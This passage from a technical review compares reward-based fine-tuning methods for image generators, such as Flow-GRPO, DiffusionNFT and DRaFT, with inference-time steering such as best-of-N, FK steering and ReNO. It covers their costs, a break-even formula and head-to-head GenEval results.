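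4. Subtract a penalty for the KL divergence between the model's steps and the base model's.

Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and six of the 24 images are correct. Each correct image gets an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. If none is correct, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. Zhang and Liu point out that this happens with probability $(1-p)^{24}$ when the success rate is $p$, which is nearly half the time at $p = 3\%$. Partial credit reduces the problem. If no image in the group shows the cup to the left of the umbrella, the model can still learn to draw both objects, though not how to arrange them.

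The usual flow sampler has no random steps to make more or less likely, so *Flow-GRPO* replaces it during training with

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\right]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon, \qquad \sigma_t = a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\Delta t$ is negative because $t$ falls. The second term in the brackets offsets the added noise, so that noisy images have the same distribution at every $t$ as under the deterministic sampler.

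Developers set the noise level $a$ by hand, and the network controls only the mean of each step. As Zhang and Liu note, the model therefore can't widen its search on a prompt where every sample fails. With $a = 0.1$, the model explored too little and learned slowly. Raising $a$ to 0.7 sped up learning, raising it to 1.0 brought no further benefit, and much higher values ruined the images and the training run. The chosen value, 0.7, gives about half the noise of the memoryless schedule in *Adjoint Matching*, so in theory some of the starting-noise bias remains.

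The KL penalty takes little compute. Each step of the fine-tuned and original models is a Gaussian with the same variance, so the divergence is proportional to the squared difference between their velocities. Training can also use rougher images. Sampling them in 10 steps instead of 40 made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. After training, users return to the deterministic sampler and the full 40 steps.

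It is hard to tell from one final score which steps deserve the credit. Flow-GRPO gives every step the same advantage, whether it shaped the layout or a small detail. Liu and colleagues survey ways to assign credit more precisely. DenseGRPO scores the predicted clean image at each step and credits the step with the improvement. This raised PickScore from 22.5 to 23.1, but it means scoring unfinished images again. TreeGRPO and BranchGRPO instead branch several images from one noisy image and compare their final scores.

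### DiffusionNFT

The stochastic sampler is an inconvenience, since flow models give better images without it. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, dispense with it by returning to the denoising task on which developers train base models:

1. Generate a group of images for each prompt with any sampler, and score them.
2. Convert each score into a number $q$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an image of average quality in its group.
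3. Add noise to each image and compute the velocity $v$ that would lead back to it.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss

$$q\,\lVert v^+ - v\rVert^2 + (1-q)\,\lVert v^- - v\rVert^2, \qquad v^{\pm} = v_{\text{old}} \pm \beta\,(v_\theta - v_{\text{old}})$$

Here $v_{\text{old}}$ is the velocity of the model that generated the images, and $\beta$ controls the size of the change. For a good image, the loss pulls $v_\theta$ towards the velocity that leads to that image. For a bad image, it pulls the reflection of $v_\theta$ towards that velocity, which pushes $v_\theta$ away. When Zheng and colleagues removed this push, rewards collapsed almost at once.

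DiffusionNFT needs only finished images and their scores, not probabilities or a record of the denoising path. Deterministic samplers gave better results than stochastic ones, probably because the generated images also serve as training data. In a direct comparison on GenEval, DiffusionNFT reached 0.98 within about 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The model trained with DiffusionNFT also runs without classifier-free guidance, although the base model scores only 0.24 that way.

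### Gradients during sampling: reward guidance and ReNO

A reward's score measures how good an image is, but only its gradient shows how to change each pixel to improve it. Computing that gradient requires a differentiable reward. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are differentiable because they are neural networks, while file size, GenEval's counting rules and human ratings are not.

Reward guidance uses the gradient at each denoising step. The software predicts the clean image, scores it, and backpropagates through the scorer and the generator to find how the score depends on the noisy image. It then shifts the next step:

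$$\mu \;\longrightarrow\; \mu + \lambda\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_t}\, r\big(\hat{x}_0(x_t)\big)$$

Guidance uses the ideal correction but replaces the soft value with the reward of the clean estimate $\hat{x}_0$. Blurred early estimates therefore affect it at every step, not just at a few checks. When Singhal and colleagues guided Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward, the ImageReward score rose from 0.19 to 0.67, but the GenEval score rose only from 0.44 to 0.45. FK steering with four particles reached 0.90 on ImageReward and 0.54 on GenEval in less than half the time. Using guidance inside FK steering raised these scores to 1.29 and 0.56 but took much more computation.

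*ReNO* avoids unfinished images by working with one-step generators. It generates a complete image, scores it, backpropagates to the starting noise $z$, moves the noise a little, and repeats this up to 50 times:

$$z \;\leftarrow\; z + \eta\,\nabla_z\Big[K(z) + \sum_i w_i\, r_i\big(g(z), c\big)\Big], \qquad K(z) = (d-1)\log\lVert z\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2$$

The $r_i$ are differentiable rewards with weights $w_i$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $d$ is the number of values in the noise array. $K$ is largest when $z$ has length $\sqrt{d-1}$, which is typical of Gaussian noise, so it keeps the search near inputs the generator can handle. Earlier methods did the same with multi-step generators, but gradients through many steps tend to explode or vanish.

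### Gradients during training: DRaFT, AlignProp and Adjoint Matching

The same gradient can be used to update the model's weights. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) presents DRaFT, which generates an image in the usual way, scores it, backpropagates through the denoising steps into a LoRA, and adjusts the LoRA to raise the score. AlignProp also backpropagates through the whole denoising chain, according to *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025).

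Storing every intermediate result of a 50-step chain would take too much memory, so DRaFT stores only the input to each step and recomputes the rest. The gradients can still explode. Clark and colleagues found that backpropagating through only the last step gave the most reward for a given amount of computation. The gradient then reflects only how the weights affect the last step, although the updated weights are used at every step. ReFL, the older method from *ImageReward*, stops denoising at a random late step and scores the estimate of the clean image at that point.

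Fine-tuning with the reward's gradient provides far more information per image than fine-tuning with the score alone. DRaFT, which uses the gradient, trained more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which uses only the score, on a reward for aesthetic quality with 45 animal names as prompts.

Adjoint Matching, which aims at the tilted distribution, generates images with its memoryless sampler and takes the gradient of the reward at each finished image. It then carries that gradient backwards through the base model's steps to estimate how a change at each step would have affected the reward. The network learns by regression to adjust the base velocity according to these estimates. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) notes that this "lean" backward pass omits computationally demanding terms that depend on the fine-tuned model's own changes. The signal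 is therefore not the true gradient during training, but the optimum stays the same.

*Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that DDPO, Flow-GRPO, ReFL, DRaFT and Adjoint Matching are all forms of one regression. Each trains the model to match the base model's output plus an estimate of the soft value's gradient, and the methods differ mainly in how they estimate that gradient. Estimates from reward gradients have little random error, but those that rely on a prediction of the clean image are badly biased at high noise levels. Estimates from reward values alone are unbiased but grow noisier towards the end of denoising. By using more samples where estimates from reward values are weak, Lee and colleagues reached 0.97 on GenEval with about a fifth of the training compute of TempFlow-GRPO, a successor to Flow-GRPO.

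### What each method requires

| Method | Needs from the reward | Scores unfinished images | Generator weights | Stochastic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | ranked pairs only | no | changes them | no |
| Best-of-N | score | no | no access needed | no |
| FK steering | score | yes, at a few steps | runs them step by step | yes |
| DDPO, Flow-GRPO | score | no | changes them | in training |
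| DiffusionNFT | score | no | changes them | no |
| Reward guidance | gradient | yes, at every step | backpropagates through them | no |
| ReNO | gradient | no | backpropagates through them | no |
| DRaFT, AlignProp | gradient | no | changes them | no |
| ReFL | gradient | yes, late in denoising | changes them | no |
| Adjoint Matching | gradient | no | changes them | in training |

When a reward is slow to compute, the user's wait depends more on how many rounds of scoring must run in sequence than on how many images are scored. Suppose a scorer takes two seconds per image and can handle many images in parallel. Best-of-16 adds two seconds, because all sixteen images can be scored together. FK steering with five checks adds ten seconds, because each check has to finish before denoising continues. Fifty iterations of ReNO add at least 100 seconds. A fine-tuned model adds no scoring time,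 because all the scoring took place during training.

When each call to the reward costs money, the number of calls matters. Best-of-16 takes 16 calls per picture, and FK steering with four particles and five checks takes 20. Training needs many calls up front. In the comparison by Clark and colleagues, DDPO used 50,000 calls to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4, as many as best-of-16 would use for 3,125 pictures. DiffusionNFT scores 1,152 images in each round of training, 24 for each of 48 prompts. A paid service also usually returns only a score, which rules out every method that needs the reward's gradients.

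People can choose among finished images, so they can do the selection in best-of-N. They are poorly suited to FK steering, where they would have to rate blurred pictures several times while generation pauses, and to reinforcement learning, which needs new ratings in every round. Diffusion-DPO suits them better because they can vote once, before training starts, and developers can reuse the votes. Developers can instead train a scorer such as ImageReward on the votes. It supplies unlimited scores and gradients to any method in the table, but the generator is then optimised for a prediction of what people like.

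## What does each method cost per image, and when does training pay for itself?

A fine-tuned model normally generates an image as fast as its base model. Steering slows every image, by a factor of about three in mild cases and several hundred in extreme ones. Singhal and colleagues timed Stable Diffusion 1.5 on an A100, a common data-centre GPU. Eyring and colleagues timed three step-distilled models. They ran SD-Turbo and SANA-Sprint with one step per image; FLUX.1-schnell takes four.

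| Generator | Method | Seconds per prompt | Multiple of a plain sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | plain sample | 2.4 | 1 |
| | FK steering, four particles | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| | reward guidance | 20 | 8 |
| | FK steering with guidance | 55 | 23 |
| SD-Turbo | plain sample | 0.2 | 1 |
| | best-of-N | 10 | 50 |
| | ReNO | 20 | 100 |
| | prompt optimisation | 95 | 475 |
| SANA-Sprint | plain sample | 0.2 | 1 |
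| | best-of-N | 15 | 75 |
| | ReNO | 30 | 150 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | plain sample | 0.7 | 1 |
| | ReNO | 40 | 57 |

Using reward gradients is slow because it adds a backward pass to every denoising step. Prompt optimisation, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, is even slower.

With the extra time, best-of-N raised SD-Turbo's GenEval score from 0.49 to 0.60, and ReNO raised it to 0.63. SANA-Sprint scores 0.70 without steering and takes 0.2 seconds per image, so generating with a newer base model can take far less time than steering an old one.

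### Computation and waiting time

Running best-of-n on several GPUs at once shortens the user's wait but doesn't reduce the total GPU time. By Bhatnagar's timings, best-of-16 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 28.7 seconds on one A100. Spread over sixteen GPUs, it would take about 1.8 seconds, but the operator would still pay for almost 29 seconds of GPU time.

FK steering can also use several GPUs, although the particles have to wait for one another at each check. With a second GPU, Singhal and colleagues cut the time for four particles from 43.5 to 21.7 seconds on SDXL, and from 8.1 to 5.0 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stable Diffusion 1.5 therefore used 10 GPU-seconds instead of 8.1. They also report that with two GPUs, the small Stable Diffusion 2.1 with FK steering beats plain SDXL in less time, 9.1 seconds against 11.5. On one GPU, the steered model takes 17.4 seconds.

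Generating several images together on one GPU can save some time. Four images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 7.3 seconds together, compared with 9.6 seconds at 2.4 seconds each, because generating one image with a small model leaves part of the GPU idle. The saving was smaller on SDXL, which took 42.3 seconds instead of 46. A busy service would probably use the idle capacity for other users' requests anyway.

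Noise optimisation gains little from extra GPUs because its iterations have to run in sequence. It also needs more memory, since the GPU must keep intermediate results from the generator and the scorers for the backward pass.

### What function evaluations leave out

Most papers on search measure the budget in NFE, which leaves out the time spent on scoring. Most generators work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a decoder must turn into pixels before an ordinary picker can score it.

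In Bhatnagar's timings, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 80 function evaluations and 1.71 seconds to generate one image, or about 0.02 seconds per evaluation. Decoding a candidate takes 0.04 seconds and running a vision-language picker with 8 billion parameters takes another 0.04, so each check takes about as long as four function evaluations. Best-of-N checks each image once, at the end, which adds less than 5% to the sampling time. A search that checked after each of the 40 steps would add 3.2 seconds, so each image would take 4.9 seconds instead of 1.8, even though the number of function evaluations (NFE) would still be 80.

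Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) found in *Flash-BoN* that this omission can reverse a ranking. They compared best-of-N with three guided searches. Breadth-first search resamples a set of particles during denoising, depth-first search backtracks when the score is poor, and zeroth-order search tries noises close to the best one so far. On the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1, a video model they used for still images, breadth-first search was marginally ahead of best-of-N at high NFE budgets, but best-of-N was ahead at equal wall-clock time.

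The table gives the average score over a budget of 300 seconds per prompt on GenAI-Bench, a set of prompts that test how well images match complex descriptions. FLUX.1-dev is a 12-billion-parameter flow model.

| Method | Wan 2.1, 1.3B | Wan 2.1, 14B | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Depth-first search | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Zeroth-order search | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
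| Best-of-N | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Best-of-N also beat the three searches on GenEval and on a third benchmark, in one case by only 0.01. But the set-up put guided search at a disadvantage. The picker was a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, and frequent checks would take less compute with a lighter scorer such as ImageReward. The searches also need a stochastic sampler, which can lower the quality of FLUX.1-dev's images. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against frequent checks with a large picker than against guided search in general.

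Gradient search did no better than best-of-N at equal time. On FLUX.1-schnell, ReNO averaged 0.689 and best-of-N 0.708. In the timings by Eyring and colleagues, ReNO ran for twice as long as best-of-N on both one-step models, which may explain part of its higher GenEval scores there.

### Making search cheaper

Dropping weak candidates early can reduce the compute that best-of-N needs. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, Guimaraes and Perona (2026) start with twice as many seeds as best-of-N. They score the clean estimates and keep half the candidates after a quarter of the steps, then halve the number again at the midpoint. With enough compute for four full images, eight seeds run for the first quarter of the steps, four for the second, and two for the rest, which adds up to 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 full images.

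The table shows time and peak memory on one H200 GPU, with ImageReward as the scorer.

| Base model | Best-of-4 | Pruning, eight seeds to two | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.7 s, 4.3 GiB | 3.0 s, 5.3 GiB | 4.7 s, 5.3 GiB |
| SDXL | 12.5 s, 8.3 GiB | 13.7 s, 13.3 GiB | 23.9 s, 10.8 GiB |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 36.0 s, 29.9 GiB | 37.6 s, 34.9 GiB | 71.7 s, 33.9 GiB |

Early scoring makes best-of-4 take 5% to 13% longer. Memory use can increase more, by 60% on SDXL. But pruning raised the GenEval score from 0.542 to 0.574 on one base model. Human annotators judged that 62.4% of the images from pruning matched the prompt, compared with 59.4% for best-of-4.

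Pruning too early can reduce accuracy. Bhatnagar ran sixteen images for 8 of 40 steps, then finished only the one with the best preview. This used 31% of the compute of full best-of-16, but the share of prompts with a correct result fell by about 7 points. On the 87 prompts used to choose the setting, the loss had been only 1.2 points. Pruning at step 16 and finishing the best two matched the accuracy of full best-of-16 with 53% of the compute, though Bhatnagar chose this setting after seeing the test results. Using the saved compute to start 32 seeds, which brought the total back to about that of full best-of-16, improved accuracy by only 1.8 points.

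Flash-BoN, by Rawal and colleagues, reduces the compute needed for each candidate by generating rough drafts. It stops denoising slightly early, skips a few layers of the network, and at most steps extrapolates the layers' outputs from earlier steps instead of computing them. On the smaller Wan model, it skips two layers and computes the others in full only at every fifth step. The picker scores all the drafts, then compares the leading ones in pairs because single scores often tie for first place. The sampler then finishes the winning draft at full quality.

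Flash-BoN matched best-of-N's full-budget score 3.3 times as fast on the smaller Wan model, 1.9 times as fast on FLUX.1-dev and 7.5 times as fast on FLUX.1-schnell. Finding the right mix of shortcuts takes about three hours per model, and a random mix did worse than plain best-of-N. Using a 72-billion-parameter model instead of a 7-billion-parameter one to pick among the candidates gave worse results in the same time, because the larger model was slower and the search covered fewer candidates.

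How long a search takes to reach a given score also depends on how it divides computation among the denoising steps. In *Verifier Threshold*, Sundaresha, Haridas and colleagues (2026) studied FlowRBF, a search that tries new noises at each step until one beats the previous step's best score or the step's budget runs out. On FLUX.1-schnell, FlowRBF took 3 to 10 times as long as plain generation for GenEval gains of 8% to 12%. It moved on after even tiny improvements, so much of the budget was left for the last step, when the layout was already fixed. The researchers required a minimum improvement before each move, which shifted computation to earlier steps and reached the same scores in a quarter to half of the time.

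With one-step generators, the picker accounts for a large part of the compute. The usual procedure decodes the latent into pixels, which the picker's vision encoder then compresses again. Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, trained a picker that uses the generator's activations from partway through the network, so rejected candidates skip the remaining layers, the decoder and the vision encoder.

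On SANA-Sprint, judging candidates from the generator's activations cut the time to generate and check each one by 63%, from 277 to 102 milliseconds. The reduction for a complete run is smaller because the generator still has to finish and decode the winner. Best-of-4 fell from 1,108 to 565 milliseconds and best-of-6 from 1,662 to 767, while peak memory for best-of-6 fell from 22.2 to 12.6 GB. Given equal time, this picker beat a standard one on GenEval by 3.1% at the best-of-2 budget but by only 0.5% at the best-of-6 budget. It also works only with the generator whose activations it was trained on. Bucciarelli and colleagues trained theirs on 118,000 labelled images from SANA-Sprint.

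### The break-even point

Fine-tuning costs a lot once, and after that each prompt costs a single image. Bhatnagar calculates how many prompts a service must handle before this becomes cheaper than best-of-N. The calculation uses five quantities:

- $H$ is the training cost in GPU-hours.
- $N$ is the number of base-model images per prompt.
- $g$ is the GPU time in seconds to sample one image.
- $d$ is the time to decode it.
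- $s$ is the time the picker takes to score it.

After $M$ prompts, the fine-tuned model has used $3600H + M(g+d)$ GPU-seconds, including its training. Best-of-N has used $MN(g+d+s)$. Setting the two equal and solving for $M$ gives the break-even number of prompts:

$$M^* = \frac{3600\,H}{N(g+d+s) - (g+d)}$$

For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, sampling and decoding an image takes 1.75 seconds, and running the picker on it takes 0.04. With $N = 16$, each prompt takes $16 \times 1.79 - 1.75 \approx 26.9$ seconds longer than generating one image with the fine-tuned model. A training run of 1,000 GPU-hours, or 3.6 million seconds, therefore breaks even after about 134,000 prompts. With $N = 4$, the difference is 5.4 seconds and the break-even point rises to about 665,000 prompts.

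1,000 GPU-hours would produce about two million images. Best-of-16 makes fifteen extra images per prompt, so its extra images would reach that total after about 133,000 prompts, compared with about 667,000 for best-of-4, which makes three extra.

Reported training compute varies widely. Bhatnagar cites the code repository's owner as saying that training Flow-GRPO on GenEval took about 2,000 A800 GPU-hours, and counts these as A100 hours. A newer method by Choi and colleagues reached 0.95 on GenEval after about 90 hours on H100s, or about 270 A100 hours if each H100 hour counts as three. The table applies the formula to both figures and to the round number.

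| Training cost (A100 hours) | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 180,000 | 77,000 | 36,000 | 17,500 |
| 1,000 | 665,000 | 286,000 | 134,000 | 65,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,330,000 | 573,000 | 267,000 | 130,000 |

If fine-tuning takes 2,000 GPU-hours, a service that would otherwise run best-of-16 on 10,000 prompts a day would save that much compute in under four weeks. A design studio with 200 prompts a day would need more than three and a half years, and it would probably have replaced the base model by then.

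Using low-compute drafts may further reduce the compute needed for training. Rawal and colleagues modified Flow-GRPO to generate 16 drafts per prompt and train on only the six best and two worst. After 60 training steps, this version matched the final score of ordinary Flow-GRPO, which took about ten times as many steps. The drafts didn't lengthen the sampling stage. The two versions' final scores were close, however, at 0.699 and 0.692.

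### When the formula needs adjusting

The formula compares only costs, so it is fair only if $N$ is large enough for best-of-N to match the quality of one image from the fine-tuned model. The required $N$ depends on the kind of prompt and on the picker, and for some prompts no practical $N$ is enough. The break-even point is especially sensitive to $N$ when $N$ is small. If $N = 2$ were enough, it would take almost two million prompts to recover 1,000 GPU-hours of training.

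Best-of-N also doesn't have to make all $N$ images every time. If a reliable picker checks them one by one, generation can stop at the first correct image. Suppose the base model is right 30% of the time. With a limit of sixteen, the average number of images is

$$\frac{1 - 0.7^{16}}{0.3} \approx 3.3$$

At that average, the break-even point for 1,000 GPU-hours rises from 134,000 to about 860,000 prompts, but generating images in sequence makes the user wait longer. Pruning also reduces compute. Bhatnagar's setting that uses 53% of the compute takes 15.1 seconds per prompt, which raises the break-even point from 134,000 to about 270,000 prompts.

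Other changes favour training. A picker with 38 billion parameters takes 0.18 seconds per image on Bhatnagar's hardware, which lowers the break-even point for best-of-16 to about 124,000 prompts. Some fine-tuned models are faster than their base model. The DiffusionNFT model needs no classifier-free guidance, so an image takes 0.90 seconds instead of 1.75. Even a service that makes only one image per prompt would save 0.85 seconds per image and recover 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 4.2 million prompts.

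The calculation counts only prompts for which the training helps. If a tenth of a service's traffic resembles the GenEval prompts and the service would use best-of-16 only for those, it must serve 1.34 million prompts to reach 134,000 relevant ones.

The reward also has to stay the same long enough for the generator to produce the break-even number of images. A developer using best-of-N can switch to a new reward at once, but a fine-tuned generator usually has to be retrained when the reward or the base model changes. If a developer expects to retrain every three months, training saves compute only if three months of traffic exceeds the break-even number. Training a small network to supply better starting noise also avoids repeated search and takes less compute than fine-tuning the generator, but the network is still tied to one reward and one generator.

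Reported training costs generally cover one successful run. Developers often need several attempts to find settings that work, such as the noise level in Flow-GRPO, and five full-length runs would multiply the number of images needed to break even by five. Paying annotators or training a scorer to build the reward can add to the cost. That expense affects the comparison only if one method needs it and the other doesn't, as when a person picks the images in best-of-N but reinforcement learning needs an automatic scorer.

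$H$ is zero for someone who downloads an already fine-tuned model. The public Flow-GRPO and DiffusionNFT models therefore use less compute than best-of-N from the first prompt, if their reward matches what the user wants.

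## Which gives more correct images when the two are compared directly?

An early comparison favoured steering. In January 2025, Singhal and colleagues compared three base models with public fine-tuned versions of them. Each fine-tuned model generated one image per prompt. Each base model generated four, using either best-of-4 or FK steering with four particles, and the researchers kept the one with the highest ImageReward score. The table gives GenEval scores.

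| Base model | Base, one image | Fine-tuned, one image | Base, best-of-4 | Base, FK steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.437 (DDPO) | 0.546 | 0.549 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.467 (Diffusion-DPO) | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.581 (Diffusion-DPO) | 0.635 | 0.649 |

Steering was ahead on all three models, and even with two particles it beat the fine-tuned versions. This result is now mainly of historical interest, because none of the fine-tuned models had been trained on a reward that checks counts and positions the way GenEval does. The DDPO model was trained on LLaVA's descriptions of its images, and the DPO models on general preference votes. Flow-GRPO, which trained on the GenEval check, later raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95 with one image per prompt.

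The comparison also let the base models generate four images and the fine-tuned models only one. When Singhal and colleagues also applied FK steering to the DPO version of SDXL, that version scored 0.676, compared with 0.649 for steered base SDXL. The DPO version led by 0.024 when each model generated one image, and by 0.027 when both were steered. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the lead grew from 0.019 to 0.029. Steering and training therefore improved these models largely independently of each other.

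Ma and colleagues also ran a search on the DPO version of SDXL, with enough computation for 32 candidates per prompt. DPO had raised the average PickScore from 22.39 to 22.54, and the search raised it to 23.54. But the search used PickScore as one of three scorers to choose the winning image, so a large gain was to be expected. The other two scores, for visual appeal and match with the prompt, rose only slightly.

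### A picker trained on the benchmark's verdicts

Best-of-N can come close to a perfect GenEval score if the picker is good enough and N is very large. In *SANA 1.5*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated 2,048 images per prompt and raised their model's score from 0.81 to 0.96. Accuracy on position prompts rose from 59% to 96%. The same procedure raised the score of the much weaker Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.42 to 0.87.

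Xie and colleagues ran GenEval's checking program on 2.5 million images from FLUX.1-schnell and trained a small vision-language model to predict its yes-or-no verdicts. This gave their picker an unusual advantage because it learned the rules used to score the test, even though the training and test prompts didn't overlap. General-purpose models had worked less well. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave inconsistent scores to the same image and, when asked to choose among several, tended to pick the first.

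The result also mixes the two approaches, because the model that scored 0.81 was already fine-tuned. Xie and colleagues took an earlier version that scored 0.72 and trained it further on 144,000 images that had passed GenEval's check. They report a speed of about one image every four seconds on one A100, so generating 2,048 images takes more than two hours per prompt. Flow-GRPO reached nearly the same score with one image, though from a different base model.

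### A planned test on new prompts

A fair comparison needs a model fine-tuned for the task, a picker that users could run, and a judge independent of both. Bhatnagar came closest in November 2026 by comparing Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with its public Flow-GRPO version on 398 new prompts. Of these, 258 combine familiar GenEval objects in harder ways, such as "a photo of three books and four bottles". The other 140 use everyday objects that the detector in the training reward can't recognise, such as a crown and a sunflower.

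The picker was InternVL3.5, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters, which answered one yes-or-no question about each image. An image counted as correct only if it passed two automatic judges. The detector judge applied GenEval's rules to the output of a different object detector. The vision-language judge, Qwen3-VL, answered separate questions about each object, number, colour and position.

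Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar fixed the picker, the budget of 16 images and a single main test in a written plan. The plan was a time-stamped file in a private repository, so it offers less assurance than a public registration. Bhatnagar also used separate prompts to choose the classifier-free guidance strength that worked best for best-of-16, so the base model wasn't tested with settings tuned for single images.

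Each model generated at least 32 images per prompt from the same seeds. A single random draw of 16 would make the result depend on luck, so Bhatnagar averaged over every possible draw. If the picker ranks $n$ images by score, the image at rank $j$ wins when it is in the draw and no higher-ranked image is. Its chance of winning is

$$P_j = \binom{n-j}{N-1} \Big/ \binom{n}{N}$$

and the expected accuracy is the sum of these chances over the images that the judges pass. With 32 stored images and $N = 16$, the picker's favourite wins half of the draws and its second choice about a quarter. The table shows the percentage of prompts with a correct image.

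| | Familiar objects | New objects | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one image | 27.2 | 67.1 | 41.2 |
| Fine-tuned model, one image | 54.6 | 92.8 | 68.0 |
| Base model, best-of-16 with PickScore | 31.7 | 73.9 | 46.5 |
| Base model, best-of-16 with the vision-language picker | 46.0 | 82.3 | 58.8 |
| Base model, best-of-16 with a perfect picker | 67.0 | 91.4 | 75.6 |
| Fine-tuned model, best-of-16 with the vision-language picker | 68.6 | 94.9 | 77.8 |

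In the main test, best-of-16 with the base model was 9.3 points less accurate than a single image from the fine-tuned model (95% confidence interval 5.7 to 12.8). Doubling the number of images to 32 raised the base model's accuracy only to 60.3%.

The sixteen images included one that both judges would pass for 75.6% of prompts, but the picker chose such an image for only 58.8%. A perfect picker, which always finds an acceptable image if there is one, would need far fewer images. Bhatnagar defines the exchange rate as the smallest $N$ at which best-of-N matches one fine-tuned image:

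$$N^* = \min\{N \ge 1 : A(N) \ge a_{\text{RL}}\}$$

Here $A(N)$ is the accuracy of best-of-N with the base model, and $a_{\text{RL}}$ is the accuracy of one image from the fine-tuned model. With a perfect picker, the exchange rate was 7.5 (confidence interval 5.9 to 10.0), interpolated between whole values of $N$. No practical picker reached the fine-tuned model's accuracy with 32 images. Even the GenEval reward, which was used in training, was a slightly worse picker than the vision-language model on the familiar objects (43.2% against 46.0%).

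### What people saw

The main result depended on which of the two automatic judges scored the images. Best-of-16 was 9.6 points behind with the detector judge alone and 2.0 points ahead with the vision-language judge alone. Bhatnagar therefore asked three people, none of them an author of the study, to label images without telling them which model had made each one. Two of them labelled the same 100 images and agreed on 98.

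In the first check, people judged one best-of-16 winner and one fine-tuned image for every prompt, and rated 70.4% of the winners and 75.9% of the fine-tuned images correct, a gap of 5.5 points. A second check with a new random sample gave 71.1% and 77.6%, a gap of 6.5 points. The second check is stronger evidence because Bhatnagar wrote its plan before sampling the images. The first was not planned in advance, and its result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study.

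These averages hide large differences between types of prompt. The next table gives the percentage of images that people judged correct in the first check, and the gap in both checks. A negative gap means the fine-tuned model did better.

| Prompt type | Prompts | Best-of-16 | Fine-tuned, one image | Gap, first check | Gap, second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Familiar objects* | | | | | |
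| Five of one object | 18 | 38.9 | 38.9 | 0.0 | −5.6 |
| Two kinds of object, each with a number | 60 | 36.7 | 18.3 | +18.3 | +18.3 |
| Three objects | 60 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Three objects, each with a colour | 60 | 71.7 | 78.3 | −6.7 | −8.3 |
| Colours and a position | 60 | 48.3 | 85.0 | −36.7 | −38.3 |
| *New objects* | | | | | |
| One object | 23 | 100.0 | 95.7 | +4.3 | 0.0 |
| Two objects | 25 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
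| Counting | 26 | 96.2 | 100.0 | −3.8 | 0.0 |
| Colours | 26 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Position | 19 | 52.6 | 89.5 | −36.8 | −42.1 |
| Two objects, each with a colour | 21 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The fine-tuned model's lead comes almost entirely from the 79 prompts that place one object left of, right of, above or below another. On the other 319 prompts, best-of-16 was ahead by 2.2 points in the first check and 1.6 in the second, but these differences could be due to chance. Best-of-16 was clearly better on prompts with two kinds of object in given numbers. The Flow-GRPO training prompts never include more than one counted kind, which may explain why the fine-tuned model did worse on these, though Bhatnagar didn't test this.

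The overall gap therefore depends on the share of prompts that specify a position. In this set about 20% do, close to GenEval's 18%. At the rates from the first check, the two options would tie if about 6% of prompts specified a position, and the fine-tuned model would lead by about 17 points if half did.

### Missing images and missed images

Best-of-N can fail because the base model produced no correct image or because the automatic picker didn't select one. To distinguish these causes, Bhatnagar had people look through up to eight base-model images for each prompt and stop at the first correct one. On prompts that didn't specify a position, they found a correct image among the first three for 76.2% of prompts, while 75.9% of single fine-tuned images were correct. With eight images, the base model was 10 percentage points ahead. People found the correct images more reliably than the automatic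 picker did.

On position prompts, people found a correct image among eight from the base model for only 52% of prompts, while a single image from the fine-tuned model was correct for 92%. For 38 of these 79 prompts, all eight base-model images were wrong, so no method of choosing among them could have given a correct one.

This exercise somewhat favours the base model, because the labeller had up to eight chances to mistakenly accept a wrong image in each series, but only one with each fine-tuned image. But the split between the two kinds of prompt appears no matter who picks the image. The table lists all the comparisons that people judged and gives each result as the difference in points from one fine-tuned image. "Both judges" means that the two automatic judges chose the image and people then decided whether it was correct.

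| Picker | Base images per prompt | Without a position | With a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, 8 billion parameters, first check | 16 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| Same picker, second check | 16 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| Vision-language model, 38 billion parameters | 16 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Both judges | 8 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Both judges | 32 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person | 8 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

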